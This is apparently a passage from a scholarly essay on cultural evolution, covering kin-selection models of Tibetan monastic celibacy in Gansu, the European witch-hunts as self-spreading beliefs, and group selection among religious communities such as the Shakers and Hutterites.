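Tureček, Fořt and Flegr (2025) give general thresholds for when relatives gain fitness from one brother's celibacy in *Crusaders, monks and family fortunes*, a paper mainly about birth order and homosexuality. If the celibate brother forgoes *C* children and his elder brother has *B* more as a result, the parents gain when *B* > *C*, the elder brother when *B* > *C*/2, and the celibate brother only when *B* > 2*C*. If the brothers would otherwise split the farm, the parents therefore gain only if half a farm supports fewer than half as many children as a whole one. That is plausible where a divided plot is too small to marry on.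 They stress that elder brothers have the most to gain, but the elder brother of a seven-year-old rarely has the power to send him to a monastery.

Micheletti and colleagues' model adds competition between neighbours. Each boy becomes celibate with some probability before he is old enough to marry. The other young men stay or move to another village, then compete for a limited number of opportunities to marry and have children. A monk gives up his own chance, a fitness loss of *c*. If that is all he does, any man in the village may take his place, including unrelated men, and celibacy never raises the inclusive fitness of either the boy or his parents. For it to do so, the benefit has to go to his brothers in particular.

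Suppose, then, that having a monk in the family also makes his brothers more competitive, by an amount *b*. A boy increases his inclusive fitness by becoming a monk if

−*c* + *cR* + *b*(*r* − *R*) > 0,

where *r* is his relatedness to his brothers and *R* is his relatedness to the boys of his village in general, reduced to allow for those who move away. The first term is the chance he gives up. The second is there because a relative may take his place. In the third, his brothers gain, but partly at the expense of other boys to whom he may also be related.

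Parents are as closely related to the monk as to his brothers. Putting their relatedness to each boy into the same expression gives (*b* − *c*) multiplied by a positive number, so the monk's celibacy raises their inclusive fitness whenever *b* > *c*. They should favour it in many cases where it goes against the boy's own genetic interests. Biologists call this parent–offspring conflict.

Both *b* and *c* depend on the fraction *x* of boys who become monks. The value of *c* is 1/(1 − *x*), because as more boys become monks, each remaining man has fewer rivals, and a boy who takes vows gives up a better chance of reproducing. The benefit *b* shrinks as *x* rises, because a monk brother gives a man little advantage over his rivals when most of them have one too. The share of monks settles where *b* and *c* are equal.

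The share of sons who become monks depends heavily on who decides, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, a man's competitiveness is 1 + *kx*, where *x* is now the share of his brothers who are monks. Parents have the most grandchildren when (1 − *x*)(1 + *kx*) is largest, which happens at *x* = (*k* − 1)/(2*k*). If sons decided for themselves, in a village large enough that neighbours were hardly related, the share would be (*k* − 2)/(3*k*). With *k* = 3, parents would send a third of their sons, but only a ninth would choose to go. With *k* = 1.5, parents would send a sixth, and none would choose to go.

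### The dispute over the Gansu figures

von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, objected to almost every step from these figures to the conclusion. Their most important objection is arithmetical. In a family with two sons, the layman must have twice as many children as he otherwise would to make up for the monk, and 1.75 is less than two. They grant that 1.75 would be enough with three sons, but argue that few families have that many, because government policy limits families in the area to three children. (The limit dates from the late 1980s, so many of the men in the study grew up in families it did not affect.) They also accuse the original paper of misreading its own model, which requires the benefit to brothers to exceed the monk's loss. Showing that brothers benefit is not enough.

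The original team answered in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2023). They narrowed the comparison to 134 first-born men with exactly one younger brother. Men whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as men whose brother was not. The team also argued that a first-born need not have twice as many children to offset the monk's childlessness, because younger brothers have fewer children than first-borns anyway. Among laymen with a brother, first-borns averaged 1.08 children and younger brothers 0.45.

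These averages allow a rough calculation. An elder brother who has 1.59 times 1.08 children, rather than 1.08, gains about 0.64. That is more than the 0.45 that the monk gives up, so the parents gain grandchildren overall. The monk's own fitness falls, because his brother's children are half as closely related to him as his own would be, which makes the gain worth about 0.32 to him. If the figures are right, Gansu belongs in the middle row of the table, where parents gain from a son's celibacy and the son loses by it.

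These figures are uncertain, however. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.12 to 2.27, and parents gain only if it is at least 1.42. The sample also includes men born as late as 2000, who were about 17 at the time of the survey, and some of the childless younger brothers will have children later. The monk's real loss is therefore probably greater than 0.45, which brings the required ratio closer to two.

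The critics also objected that the comparison of fathers included men with only one son, who have almost no chance of being a monk's father because first-born sons rarely become monks. Micheletti and colleagues reran the comparison on the 236 fathers with at least two sons. The estimate hardly changed, with monks' fathers having 1.14 times as many grandchildren as other fathers, but it was no longer statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from 14 per cent fewer grandchildren to 51 per cent more. This considerably weakens the original claim. The result is still evidence against the view that celibacy is simply a loss, because if nothing compensated for the monk's missing children, a father of four would expect about a quarter fewer grandchildren.

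Micheletti and colleagues say their theory does not require monks' fathers to have more grandchildren. Once the share of monks has settled at the level that suits parents, those who send a son should have as many grandchildren as those who don't. They suspect that the villages are near this level, because the practice recovered quickly after the monasteries reopened around 1980. The argument is sound, but it means that the theory fits either an advantage or no difference, and only a clear loss would count against it.

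Some of the other complaints have adequate answers. von Pein and colleagues asked why the team had measured the age at which monks' sisters-in-law first gave birth instead of counting their children. A later count supported the original claim, finding that these women had 1.24 times as many children as others. The critics had also found impossible averages and inconsistent sample sizes in the supplementary tables, and the team corrected the wording and a table legend. It declined to release the full data because 43 per cent of the grandfathers would have been identifiable, so outsiders still can't check most of the results.

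The disagreement about method is harder to settle. Micheletti and colleagues model the decision to send a son to a monastery as genetically inherited, although they think people learn the practice from one another. Critics reply that a model of genetic inheritance cannot explain a practice that spreads by learning. Micheletti and colleagues use the model only to work out whose reproductive interests the practice serves, which is a reasonable use of it. But when they say that those interests "shaped" the practice, they need to explain why parents would act in ways that serve them. Parents who care about leaving one son well provided for might serve those interests without thinking about grandchildren, in a place where prosperous sons have larger families. The same concern would not have served their genes in modern Sweden, where small families brought wealth but fewer descendants.

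### Other benefits and other societies

A monk may also help relatives live longer. In the 2025 study, Zhou and colleagues followed 713 people aged 50 or over from the same part of Gansu for about seven years. Of those in households without a monk, 9.5 per cent died, compared with 4.2 per cent of those in households with one. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, wealth, education and household size, the risk of death was 69 per cent lower in households with a monk. They suggest several possible reasons, including less competition for resources and more religious support.

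An effect that large from having a son in a monastery is hard to believe. There were only 54 deaths, 11 of them in households with a monk, and the researchers had not measured anyone's health at the start. Parents in poor health may have kept their sons at home to work, in which case the parents' good health would be a reason their sons became monks rather than a result of it. Longer life after 50 also does little for fitness unless grandparents help to raise grandchildren. Grandparents do help in another Amdo population, but the study did not test whether the survivors' grandchildren fared better.

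If competition among siblings encourages celibacy, the effect should appear in many societies. Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026), in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, looked for it in a database of ethnographies covering 352 societies, 51 of which had some form of lifelong religious celibacy. They predicted more monks where the groom's family pays for a marriage, since brothers then compete for the money, and more nuns where the bride's family pays. (Mace also co-wrote the Gansu studies.)

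The results somewhat support the predictions. Among societies with celibacy, marriage payments by the groom's side nearly doubled the odds of having monks, with a 93 per cent probability that the effect is positive. The effect of dowries on the odds of having nuns was smaller, with a 76 per cent probability that it is positive. Celibacy of either kind was clearly less common where men could have several wives, and probably more common where people inherited land. In early twentieth-century Mongolia, for example, where bride payments were widespread, up to 40 per cent of men were monks. In one Korean province where daughters received large dowries, nunneries outnumbered monasteries by three to one.

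Yet much of Africa has bride payments and almost no monks, even where Christianity is ancient. Šaffa and colleagues suggest that land there was so plentiful that brothers did not have to compete for it. Hindu families faced heavy dowries but did not send daughters to convents, perhaps because dowry inflation is recent, or because some families killed infant girls instead. These explanations may be right, but they were proposed after the results were known. The study also did not directly measure sibling competition or how many descendants anyone had, and it counted a society as having no celibates when its ethnographers mentioned none.

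Religion explained about twice as much of the variation in celibacy as descent from a common ancestral society did. Buddhist and Christian societies were especially likely to practice celibacy, and they largely accounted for the patterns the study found. Marriage payments may affect how many monks a Buddhist society has, but families must already be Buddhist to send a son to a Buddhist monastery.

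### Why there is a monastery to send him to

Parents can keep a farm in one piece without making a son celibate. They can leave everything to the eldest and let the rest join the army, or marry several brothers to one wife, as some Himalayan families did. Micheletti and colleagues acknowledge that celibacy can serve parents only where their culture already recognizes it as a way of life. When the Chinese government closed the monasteries in 1958, parents in Gansu could not make their sons monks for about twenty years, and they did not create a substitute institution even though they had an interest in keeping their herds undivided.

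The family's interest also does not explain where the ideal came from. Qirko (2004), in *Altruistic Celibacy, Kin-Cue Manipulation, and the Development of Religious Institutions*, describes renouncers in northeast India around the sixth century BCE who left their families and lived by begging. Growing towns, safer roads and rich merchants supplied them with recruits and patrons, and some groups of renouncers became settled communities with common rules. Some of the first renouncers may have reached their way of life by reflection, in which case its later usefulness to parents would partly explain why it spread but not how it began.

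The monastery also benefits. A celibate has no children to provide for, so his time and labour can go to the order. Gifts that a Buddhist monk receives often pass to the order when he dies, and his relatives cannot claim them. Qirko concludes that a monk's family usually gains little materially, and may even lose money on his ordination. This is compatible with the Gansu findings, because Qirko considers what a monk sends home, while Micheletti and colleagues consider the family property he leaves to his brothers. In Burma a man entering the order gives up his right to inherit, which leaves more for his brothers, so his vow can benefit both his parents and the monastery.

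Another possibility is that lay people trust a teacher who has visibly given up so much, so celibacy helps to spread the beliefs of those who practise it. Micheletti and colleagues mention this as a rival to their own explanation. The Gansu data do not exclude it, and it could be true in a society where monks' families also benefit.

### How a monk comes to want it

When a boy of seven becomes a monk, his parents have made the decision for him, and they may have several reasons. Tibetan parents have told researchers that they wanted religious merit, that a lama had advised them to send a sick son to the monastery if he recovered, that they were too poor to keep him, or that they wanted to avoid dividing the herd. In some cases the boy had shown an interest in monks. None of these reasons is about having more grandchildren. The practice can therefore increase the parents' genetic fitness even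 though neither they nor the monk intend this, and even though it reduces the monk's own.

Most monks do not experience their vocation as somebody else's plan, and a monastery would not last long if its members resented being there. Qirko attributes their commitment to the way monasteries imitate families. People recognize relatives by having grown up with them, by resemblance and by the kinship terms they use. Monasteries take recruits young, limit their contact with home, dress them alike and shave their heads. Buddhist monks are called "Sons of the Buddha", and a Burmese monk whose family could not afford his ordination calls the sponsor who paid for it "my father" or "my mother". Qirko argues that such practices lead recruits to give the order the devotion they would ordinarily reserve for relatives. The Shakers, a celibate Protestant sect, lived in communal houses they called families.

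He checked the idea against a standard sample of 186 societies and found 26 settings in which celibates lived in institutions of mostly unrelated people. Most had the practices he expected, though the descriptions were often sketchy. The study lacks a comparison with institutions that demand less of their members. Many boarding schools also take children young and put them in uniform, but their pupils go on to marry. Gansu doesn't fit the idea perfectly either, since monks there keep in touch with their families and may visit them.

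Adult monks can reconsider whether to stay. A man who has studied Buddhist texts for twenty years may endorse his life for reasons unrelated to his parents' property, and those reasons can be good however he came to the monastery. But his staying is weak evidence that he has such reasons, because few monks leave and those who do face public disapproval and exclusion. Most monks would surely not have reached this goal if they had lived among neighbours who had never heard of it.

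The effects of schooling may show how much monasticism depended on parents. Boys in Gansu can now finish compulsory education before they enter the monastery at about 13, and nearby towns offer jobs that don't depend on inheriting a herd. If the family explanation is right, far fewer boys should become monks, because they are older when they would enter, have more say in the decision and have less reason to fight over inheritance. Šaffa and colleagues count the decline of Thai monasticism in the 1960s, after similar changes, as support for their theory. But school also introduces boys to other ideas of a good life, so a decline would not by itself show that property was the reason. If many boys still took vows, the appeal of monastic life would have to explain much more than the Gansu model allows.

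## European witch-hunts as a harmful project that nobody designed

Tibetan parents may gain grandchildren when a son becomes a monk, even if that is not their aim. It is harder to find anyone who gained from the European witch-hunts. In *Witch-Hunting in European and World History*, Hutton (2024) estimates that 40,000 to 50,000 people died between 1428 and 1782 because they were accused of belonging to a satanic conspiracy that did not exist. About 80 per cent of them died between 1560 and 1640.

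The people who hunted witches believed they were defending their communities. Hofhuis and Boudry (2019) argue in *‘Viral’ Hunts?* that cultural selection both spread the ideas behind the hunts and put them together. If they are right, an elaborate ideology can develop without anyone designing it, much as eyes and wings evolved without a designer.

### An old fear and a new conspiracy

The fear that a neighbour might use harmful magic is far older than the hunts and is found on every continent. *The Agential View of Misfortune* (Planer and Sterelny, 2024) describes it among Azande farmers in Africa, the Gebusi of Papua New Guinea and the Yolngu of northern Australia. These peoples have lived apart for so long that the belief very probably arose independently several times. Features shared by all human minds may partly explain this, as with Fang ideas about ghosts.

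Shared features of the mind do not explain the belief in a satanic conspiracy, however. According to Hutton, Europe was until recently the only continent where people connected witchcraft with a complete anti-religion devoted to a supreme evil power. Medieval Christian authorities had mostly discouraged the persecution of witches, and European records from 1100 to 1300 contain fewer than fifty trials for harmful magic. The new belief appeared in the western Alps in the early fifteenth century. Historians call it the "cumulative concept of witchcraft" because it gradually combined previously separate fears.

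Each main part of the belief in witches made further accusations more likely. Witches were supposed to have gained the power to spread disease, kill livestock and ruin harvests through a pact with the Devil, so almost any misfortune could be evidence of witchcraft. They were also supposed to meet at night gatherings called sabbaths, so anyone who confessed was expected to name other witches. Suspects could name people from distant villages, because witches were believed to fly to the sabbath. Because witchcraft was thought to be practised in secret, jurists classed it as an exceptional crime, for which courts could ignore the usual limits on torture. Most suspects confessed and named others under torture.

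A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how strongly these beliefs reinforced one another. Suppose each convicted witch names *n* new people, the court tries a fraction *a* of them, and a fraction *c* of those trials end in conviction. Each conviction then leads to

*R* = *n* × *a* × *c*

further convictions. If *R* is below 1, a single conviction leads on average to a hunt with 1/(1 − *R*) victims in all. With four names, a quarter of them tried and half of those convicted, *R* is 0.5 and the hunt has two victims. If unrestricted torture raises the conviction rate to 90 per cent, *R* is 0.9 and the hunt has ten. If people also believe in large sabbaths and each suspect names twenty others, *R* is 4.5. After three more rounds of accusations the court has convicted about 117 people, and the hunt continues until the court stops believing the lists or runs out of new names.

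### The hunt at Trier

In the 1580s, after a long period of exceptionally bad weather, rumours of witchcraft spread around the German city of Trier. Courts in the nearby countryside held trials, and some suspects named people in the city. From 1586, young boys confessed to attending large sabbaths and named people they had seen there. People feared that witches were preparing new attacks, and the courts lowered their standards of proof.

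Interrogators in earlier hunts had usually been satisfied with 20 names or fewer from each suspect, but one suspect in the Trier region named 60. Earlier accusations had mostly been against poor women, but the lists now included wealthy citizens, among them Dietrich Flade, the president of the university and the richest man in town. Flade had presided over witch trials himself. He died at the stake in 1589, as did dozens of others in the city. In the countryside, villagers formed their own witch-hunting committees and killed hundreds. The worst outbreak was in the small territory of the abbey of St. Maximin, where about 500 people died, a fifth of the population, according to ProSocial World's *Witch-Hunting* (2023).

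### Who might have gained

The anthropologist Marvin Harris thought the witch-hunt system was "too well designed" to lack a hidden purpose. He proposed that the rich had invented witches so that the poor would turn their anger on one another. Other scholars suggested that the church wanted to crush its opponents, that city elites wanted to break up peasant culture, that men wanted to keep women in their place, or that judges wanted the property of the condemned. Some anthropologists thought that whole communities benefited, because attacking a common enemy relieved tensions.

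Hofhuis and Boudry object that people who promoted witch-hunts did not discuss any of these aims in the surviving documents. That alone is weak evidence, since people can hide their motives or fail to recognize them. The pattern of the trials is better evidence. Hunts broke out suddenly, stopped, and broke out again somewhere else. Women were often among the accusers, and about a quarter of the victims were men. Members of the elite accused one another, and persecutors rarely got the property of the people executed. A large hunt generally left a community poorer and more divided.

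Hutton's account of where the hunts were worst is also evidence against the idea that rulers directed them. Almost everywhere, the pressure came from ordinary people who were afraid of their neighbours. The hunts killed the most people in tiny states whose rulers could not resist a popular panic, and in places where local people ran the courts. Large states with professional judges executed far fewer.

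A few people did gain from the hunts. In 1484 a chaplain in Ravensburg invited Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, to investigate women suspected of causing bad weather and plague. Two women died. The chaplain obtained a better post in a nearby town and went on to promote a hunt that killed dozens. Later, rulers hired specialist witch commissioners, whose livelihood depended on finding witches. Planer and Sterelny likewise argue that in small-scale societies the specialists who diagnose and repel harmful magic benefit from the fear of it, though they admit that this does not explain why everyone else tolerates them. In Europe, too, ambition can explain why some men offered to hunt witches but not why so many communities believed them.

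Most historians of witchcraft now think that the hunters were simply afraid. Europe had suffered plague, a colder climate and Ottoman conquests. After 1560 Catholics and Protestants were trying to destroy each other, and Hutton thinks that these religious wars made a satanic attack on Christianity especially easy to believe in. These troubles explain why people took the threat seriously, but not why their beliefs about witches came to include so many ideas that multiplied accusations.

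### How larger hunts spread their own methods

Hofhuis and Boudry propose that the parts of the witchcraft belief accumulated through selection among hunts. People in different places held many different beliefs about witches. Most of these beliefs led to no trials, or to trials with a few victims. Some happened to produce large hunts, which attracted attention, and writers, preachers and judges then passed on the ideas behind them. The historian Brian Levack describes how new variants could arise. An inquisitor took his questions from a manual and added something from the case before him or from his imagination, and later manuals included the addition.

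The hunt at Wiesensteig in 1562 killed 62 people, an extraordinary number at the time. Reports that dozens of witches had met at the sabbath there encouraged large hunts elsewhere. After the hunt at Trier, Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part in the trials, wrote a widely used book on how to prosecute witches. Courts in other cities now expected large sabbaths, heard testimony from children and required less proof, and several of them held hunts on a similar scale. A hunt that began at Ellwangen in 1610 was more bureaucratically efficient and became a model for even larger ones in Franconia.

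This process did not require people to understand which ideas made hunts grow. Kramer's career suggests that even enthusiastic witch-hunters did not understand this. He published the *Hammer of Witches* in 1487 to persuade others to hunt witches as he did, but the book mentions the sabbath only in passing, even though the idea already existed and would have served his purpose better than almost anything else in the book. Historians have suggested that the sabbath did not suit his scholastic format, or that he disliked the idea because men were said to attend sabbaths too. Hofhuis and Boudry suggest that he did not realize how useful it was.

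They also point out that a long lull in witch trials followed Kramer's book, and they take this as a sign that deliberate design did not work well. But Hutton attributes the fall in trials in the early sixteenth century to the Reformation, which gave western Christians something else to worry about. If he is right, the lull is weak evidence about whether the book was persuasive.

In the sixteenth century, people in the province of Holland had little interest in the sabbath, and those who believed in it imagined a modest dance nearby with a few witches. Hunts there rarely went beyond a few executions. This is consistent with the idea that belief in large sabbaths made hunts large, but the influence may also have run the other way. A court that tortures suspects until they have named sixty people will conclude that sabbaths are large, while a cautious court will hear of only a few witches.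 Differences between courts could therefore explain both why people in Holland imagined small sabbaths and why hunts there were small. Hofhuis and Boudry can accept some of this, since in their account beliefs and trials influence each other.

Their examples are also mostly famous hunts. To find out how much the belief in large sabbaths mattered, one would need to know in how many places people held that belief but had only small hunts or none.

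The process also relied on people's reasoning. A magistrate who read that the courts in Trier had uncovered hundreds of witches could reasonably conclude that there were more witches than he had thought and that he should look harder. His mistake was to trust confessions obtained by torture. Careful reasoning from evidence can spread a harmful idea if the idea leads people to produce false evidence for it.

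### Whether an idea can have a purpose of its own

Richard Dawkins introduced the word "meme" in 1976 for a piece of culture that spreads by copying, such as a tune or a belief. He suggested that a meme might have evolved its features simply because they helped it spread, even at the expense of the people who hold it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan doubted this. In a passage quoted in Dennett's *Comment on Boudry* (2018), she grants that the mechanisms with which people think and learn will have side effects and mishaps, but sees no reason why they should systematically produce memes whose purposes differ from both our genes' purposes and our own. Boudry and Hofhuis (2018), in *Parasites of the Mind*, call this "Millikan's challenge" and say that talk of selfish memes is empty unless someone can answer it.

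The challenge is serious because people usually copy an idea for their own reasons. We learn a recipe because we want to eat, and the recipe spreads because it serves that purpose. If it turns out to be unhealthy, we have made a mistake, and we don't need to suppose that the recipe had a purpose that conflicted with ours.

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who defended the idea of memes, replied with the example of the lancet fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass. The climb helps the fluke reach its next host, a grazing animal, but does the ant no good. The fluke understands none of this, and the behavior evolved because flukes that made ants climb left more descendants. Dennett argued that a meme could evolve to exploit its hosts just as mindlessly.

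The example shows that something can have a purpose without a mind behind it, but whether an idea has such a purpose depends on its history. Millikan (2021) explains in *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes* that a biological mechanism functions properly when it does what selection preserved it for doing. The heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive. By the same standard, belief in large sabbaths had the function of producing accusations if it survived and spread because it produced them.

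The belief helped the hunters to get more names, but it worked against the purposes of the people who held it. A defender of Millikan could answer that it served the hunters' purpose of finding witches, but they wanted to find witches in order to be safe from them. In a place such as St. Maximin, the belief led to killing that made people much less safe and also made the region's hunts famous.

Boudry and Hofhuis reserve the term "mind parasite" for cases like this, and they reject the broader definition on which any biologically maladaptive culture is a parasite. The wish for a small family lowers genetic fitness, but a couple who want two children and have two have what they wanted. A cultural parasite harms people's interests as well as, or instead of, their fitness. (Nobody seems to know whether eager witch-hunters left fewer descendants than their neighbours did.)

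The witch-hunts also differed from simple mistakes in that their harmfulness helped them spread, since a hunt with more victims attracted more imitators. By contrast, when explorers in Australia starved on badly prepared nardoo, the harmfulness of the practice did not help it spread.

### Intentions and the trouble with memes

The philosopher Mary Midgley used the witch-hunts to argue against memes well before Hofhuis and Boudry used them in support. She accepted that the hunts might look at first like an infection, but thought the comparison explained nothing. To understand the hunts, she argued, we have to investigate people's motives and fears, or what she called "the habits of the heart".

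Hofhuis and Boudry agree that nobody can explain the hunts without people's motives. People tortured their neighbours because they were terrified of the Devil, and the same ideas might have had no effect in a society without that terror. But Hofhuis and Boudry argue that motives explain only what each person did, and not the combined result, which few people wanted and apparently nobody planned. Both points seem right. Selection among beliefs worked only through the intentions of judges, witnesses and writers, so an account of the selection still needs to describe those intentions.

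Midgley also objected to treating culture as a collection of separate units. Darwinism has no agreed core that passes unchanged from one mind to another, and the *Odyssey* contains many stories that people can remember separately. People also alter ideas deliberately when they pass them on. These are good reasons to doubt that every piece of culture behaves like a gene. Boudry and Hofhuis themselves reject "panmemetics", their term for the view that culture is nothing but a swarm of selfish memes, and Dennett does not think a separate science of memes is worth pursuing. The argument about the witch-hunts depends only on there being versions of a belief that people can tell apart, such as large and small sabbaths, and some tendency for later hunts to resemble the earlier ones that inspired them.

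Margaret Farrell, a philosopher of biology, argued in Nautilus that calling beliefs about witches "selfish" only repeats that they were self-reinforcing, because torture and forced naming obviously made witch trials reinforce themselves, and Hofhuis and Boudry describe how this happened before they mention memes. Her criticism of the word is fair, but Hofhuis and Boudry also claim that hunts that grew large passed on their methods more than others did, and that useful additions accumulated over several generations. This historical claim could be false, and it goes beyond self-reinforcement because a hunt could reinforce itself in one town without affecting what anyone believed elsewhere.

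Farrell suggests conformity as an alternative. In experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, a third of participants agreed with a group that had plainly misjudged the length of a line. Perhaps only a few people in each town really believed there were witches among them, and everyone else went along. That could help explain why panics were hard to stop. But conformity favours whatever most people already think, so it does not explain how a new belief became common. Farrell acknowledges that it also does not explain why these particular beliefs spread so well.

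### What the spread of trials can reveal

In records from 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, about a quarter of the cities held at least one witch trial between 1400 and 1650. A city's odds of holding its first trial were about 30 per cent higher when printers had issued roughly three editions of Kramer's book in the previous ten years than when they had issued one. Cities were also more likely to start holding trials if there had been recent trials nearby, or if they had direct trade links with many other cities. Unusual weather in the previous growing season made no clear difference, though it may have mattered more in villages, which these records leave out.

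The effect of Kramer's book suggests that deliberate persuasion was more important than Hofhuis and Boudry allow. Printers may only have been responding to a demand for persecution. Just five of the nine cities that printed the book held any trials, which is some evidence against this. But printers sold books far beyond their own cities, so they could have been responding to demand elsewhere.

The influence of nearby trials is even harder to interpret. Magistrates may have imitated their neighbours, but a suspect in one town may also have named someone in the next, in which case the second trial continued the first. The same travelling expert may have advised both courts, or both towns may have feared the same war.

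These figures show when each city first held a trial, so they don't directly test whether selection among variants built the belief. Hofhuis and Boudry mainly ask why some hunts became so large. A direct test would require recording what each court believed about the sabbath, whether it accepted the testimony of children and how freely it used torture, then checking whether later courts copied the beliefs and practices behind the largest hunts more often than others. If later courts copied whatever was nearby or came from a prestigious author, regardless of how many victims it had produced, imitation or persuasion would explain the spread, and the apparent design would need another explanation.

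### Learning from the damage

After about 1630, hunts became smaller and rarer. Hofhuis and Boudry compare the hunts to a disease so deadly that it kills its hosts before they can infect others. The largest hunts frightened people and led to better criticism of the courts' methods, and they seldom recurred in the same place. A few decades after Trier's great hunt, the city's records described it in anguished terms.

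Hutton calls witch-hunting a failed experiment. Towns that killed their witches did not have better harvests or healthier children. This suggests that people could judge the practice by its results, but often only after a disaster in their own town. Hutton also attributes the decline of witch-hunting to changes unrelated to people's reasoning about witches, including a milder climate, the retreat of the Ottomans and a stalemate between Catholics and Protestants. Judges began to doubt the evidence in particular cases long before most people doubted that witches existed. When the courts would no longer convict, crowds attacked suspects.

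## How selection acts on sects, churches and prophetic movements

A magistrate could copy the methods of the witch-hunters at Trier without changing anything else about his court, but someone who joined the Shakers took on a whole way of life, with celibacy, shared property and strict obedience to elders. When a community like this grows or dies out, all its rules spread or decline together. If the rules themselves caused the growth or decline, this is selection among institutions. It can make a goal common even if few people would have chosen it on its own.

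### Rules that outlive the people who made them

Institutions differ in whom they admit, who owns the property, whether members may marry and how hard they look for converts. Newcomers learn the rules from older members or agree to them in writing, as Shakers did when they signed a covenant. A church usually gives its own rules to the congregations it founds. A rule can therefore long outlast everyone who first agreed to it.

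Some institutions spread because members have many children and most of the children stay. Others attract converts, or conquer their rivals and impose their own rules on them. An institution can also gain ground just by surviving while others collapse.

Selection among ideas within a group can work against selection between groups. Suppose two communes have 100 members each, and 80 people work hard in one but only 20 in the other. Members notice that shirkers eat as well as anyone else, so the share of hard workers falls by five percentage points in both communes. But the hard-working commune prospers and grows to 150 members, while the other shrinks to 50. There are now 0.75 × 150 + 0.15 × 50 = 120 hard workers among the 200 people, so their overall share has risen from 50 to 60 per cent even though it fell in each commune.

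Researchers call this cultural group selection. It works only while the groups differ. If people moved between the two communes until both had the same share of hard workers, neither would have an advantage, and shirking would keep spreading within each.

### Children and converts

In a simple model, each member of a group leaves on average

*bk*/2 + *c*

members in the next generation, where *b* is the number of children per woman, *k* is the share of those children who stay, and *c* is the number of lasting converts per member. The group grows if this is more than 1.

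The Shakers were celibate, so *b* was zero and each member had to be replaced by a convert who stayed for life. They had plenty of young people to draw on. *Tyringham by the Numbers* (Paterwic, 2013) lists 107 residents in one Massachusetts village in 1840, 64 of them adults. The other 43 must have come from outside, with or without converted parents. Nearly all of these children would have grown up by 1855, but the village then had only 37 adults, so many of the children must have left. Some adults did not stay long either, and joined in the cold months for food and shelter.

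The US government's *Census of Religious Bodies* for 1926 gives 1,728 Shakers in 1890 and 192 in 1926. At that rate, membership halved about every eleven years.

By 1959 only two Shaker villages remained, at Canterbury in New Hampshire and Sabbathday Lake in Maine. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *The Shakers Timeline*, the society's leader at Canterbury, Eldress Emma King, refused all new converts in 1963 and urged the Maine village to do the same, but it disobeyed her. Canterbury's last sister died in 1992, leaving Sabbathday Lake as the only Shaker community. This looks like selection among institutions, since the villages shared a faith and differed over one important rule. But two villages are a very small sample, and Sabbathday Lake had also gained an energetic convert, Theodore Johnson, in 1960. It had two members in 2017 and three when Sister June Carpenter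 died in November 2026, so at least one person had joined in between (Enking 2026, *One of three remaining Shakers has died*).

The Hutterites also hold property in common, but they marry and have large families. Their population in North America grew from about 440 in 1880 to about 8,500 in 1950, doubling roughly every sixteen years with few converts. Women who finished having children around 1950 had about ten each. At that rate, a group without converts keeps its size even if four out of five children leave.

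The Mormon church has grown through both conversion and births. Joseph Smith founded it in 1830, and by its own count it had more than 17 million members in 2023. That year it recorded about 250,000 converts and 94,000 new children of members. Many people on its rolls no longer attend, so these figures overstate lasting growth. Boyd and Richerson put the Mormons and the Methodists among the tiny fraction of American sects that became major churches, and cite the Shakers as a sect that failed to recruit. The Shakers have still lasted more than two centuries.

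Selection among institutions can favour goals that raise genetic fitness as well as goals that lower it. Hutterite devotion has given its followers more descendants than almost any other way of life. Shaker devotion left its followers with no descendants, so the sect could last only by recruiting people born outside it. Monasteries also depend on outside recruits, though a monk's brothers may have more children because he joined.

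### Which communes lasted

Communes are useful for studying which rules help a group survive, because people have founded many and most soon failed. The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared nineteenth-century American communes and found that religious ones lasted 25.3 years on average and secular ones 6.4 years, according to the biologist David Sloan Wilson.

Religious communes may outlast secular ones because they promise their main rewards in the next life, so members have less reason to leave when commune life disappoints them. Strict rules may also keep out people who want the benefits without the work. Uncommitted people are unlikely to give up meat, alcohol or contact with old friends, so members who do can trust one another more. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested the second explanation on 83 communes. Religious communes that demanded more of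 their members lasted longer, but secular communes that made similar demands did not. If sacrifice worked only by showing commitment, it should have helped both. Perhaps members accept a hardship more willingly when they think God requires it.

Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, doubt that religion helps communes survive. They traced 454 American communes listed in a 1995 directory and found that 86 per cent of the religious ones and 78 per cent of the others still existed in 2000. After controlling for other differences between the communes, they found that larger and older communes were more likely to survive, that owning the land multiplied the odds of survival by 2.5, and that religion no longer had a statistically significant effect. They concluded that almost all earlier researchers had been wrong about religion's effect on survival.

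That conclusion is too strong. Even after the adjustment, Bader and colleagues estimate that religion multiplied the odds of survival by about 1.5, compared with about 1.8 in the raw figures. Gaps in the data had also cut the sample to 233, so they could easily have missed a real effect of this size. Adjusting for age may hide part of the effect too, because religion may be one reason why some communes had lasted so long. The directory also left out traditional monasteries and most Hutterite colonies, which are among the most durable religious communities in the country, and Bader and colleagues removed a Hutterite entry that claimed 40,000 members. Their study does show that a commune's survival can depend on practical matters such as who holds the deeds.

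In *Of Course Religious Communities Cooperate. But Maybe…* (2013), the psychologist Robert Kurzban points out that people cooperate in many kinds of groups that have no gods or rituals. They may form religious groups for reasons other than cooperation, then cooperate because they find they have common interests. If so, cooperation could still help some religious groups outlast others, but it would not explain why people join them.

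### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Selection among institutions can favour a demanding rule if the group survives following it. In 1856 most of the Xhosa of southern Africa accepted a demand that destroyed their livelihood. The historian Peires (1987) reconstructs their beliefs in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*.

In April of that year a teenage girl named Nongqawuse began reporting messages from men long dead. They told her that witchcraft had defiled the people's cattle, and that the whole nation would rise from the dead if people killed them all. People also had to stop planting, and they had to build new houses, grain pits and cattle enclosures. New cattle would then come out of the ground, old people would be young again, and nobody would lack anything.

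Over the next thirteen months people killed about 400,000 cattle and destroyed their grain. About 40,000 Xhosa starved, and at least as many left home to look for food. The Xhosa had resisted colonial expansion for nearly eighty years, and now the Cape government gave almost all their remaining land to white settlers and its black allies.

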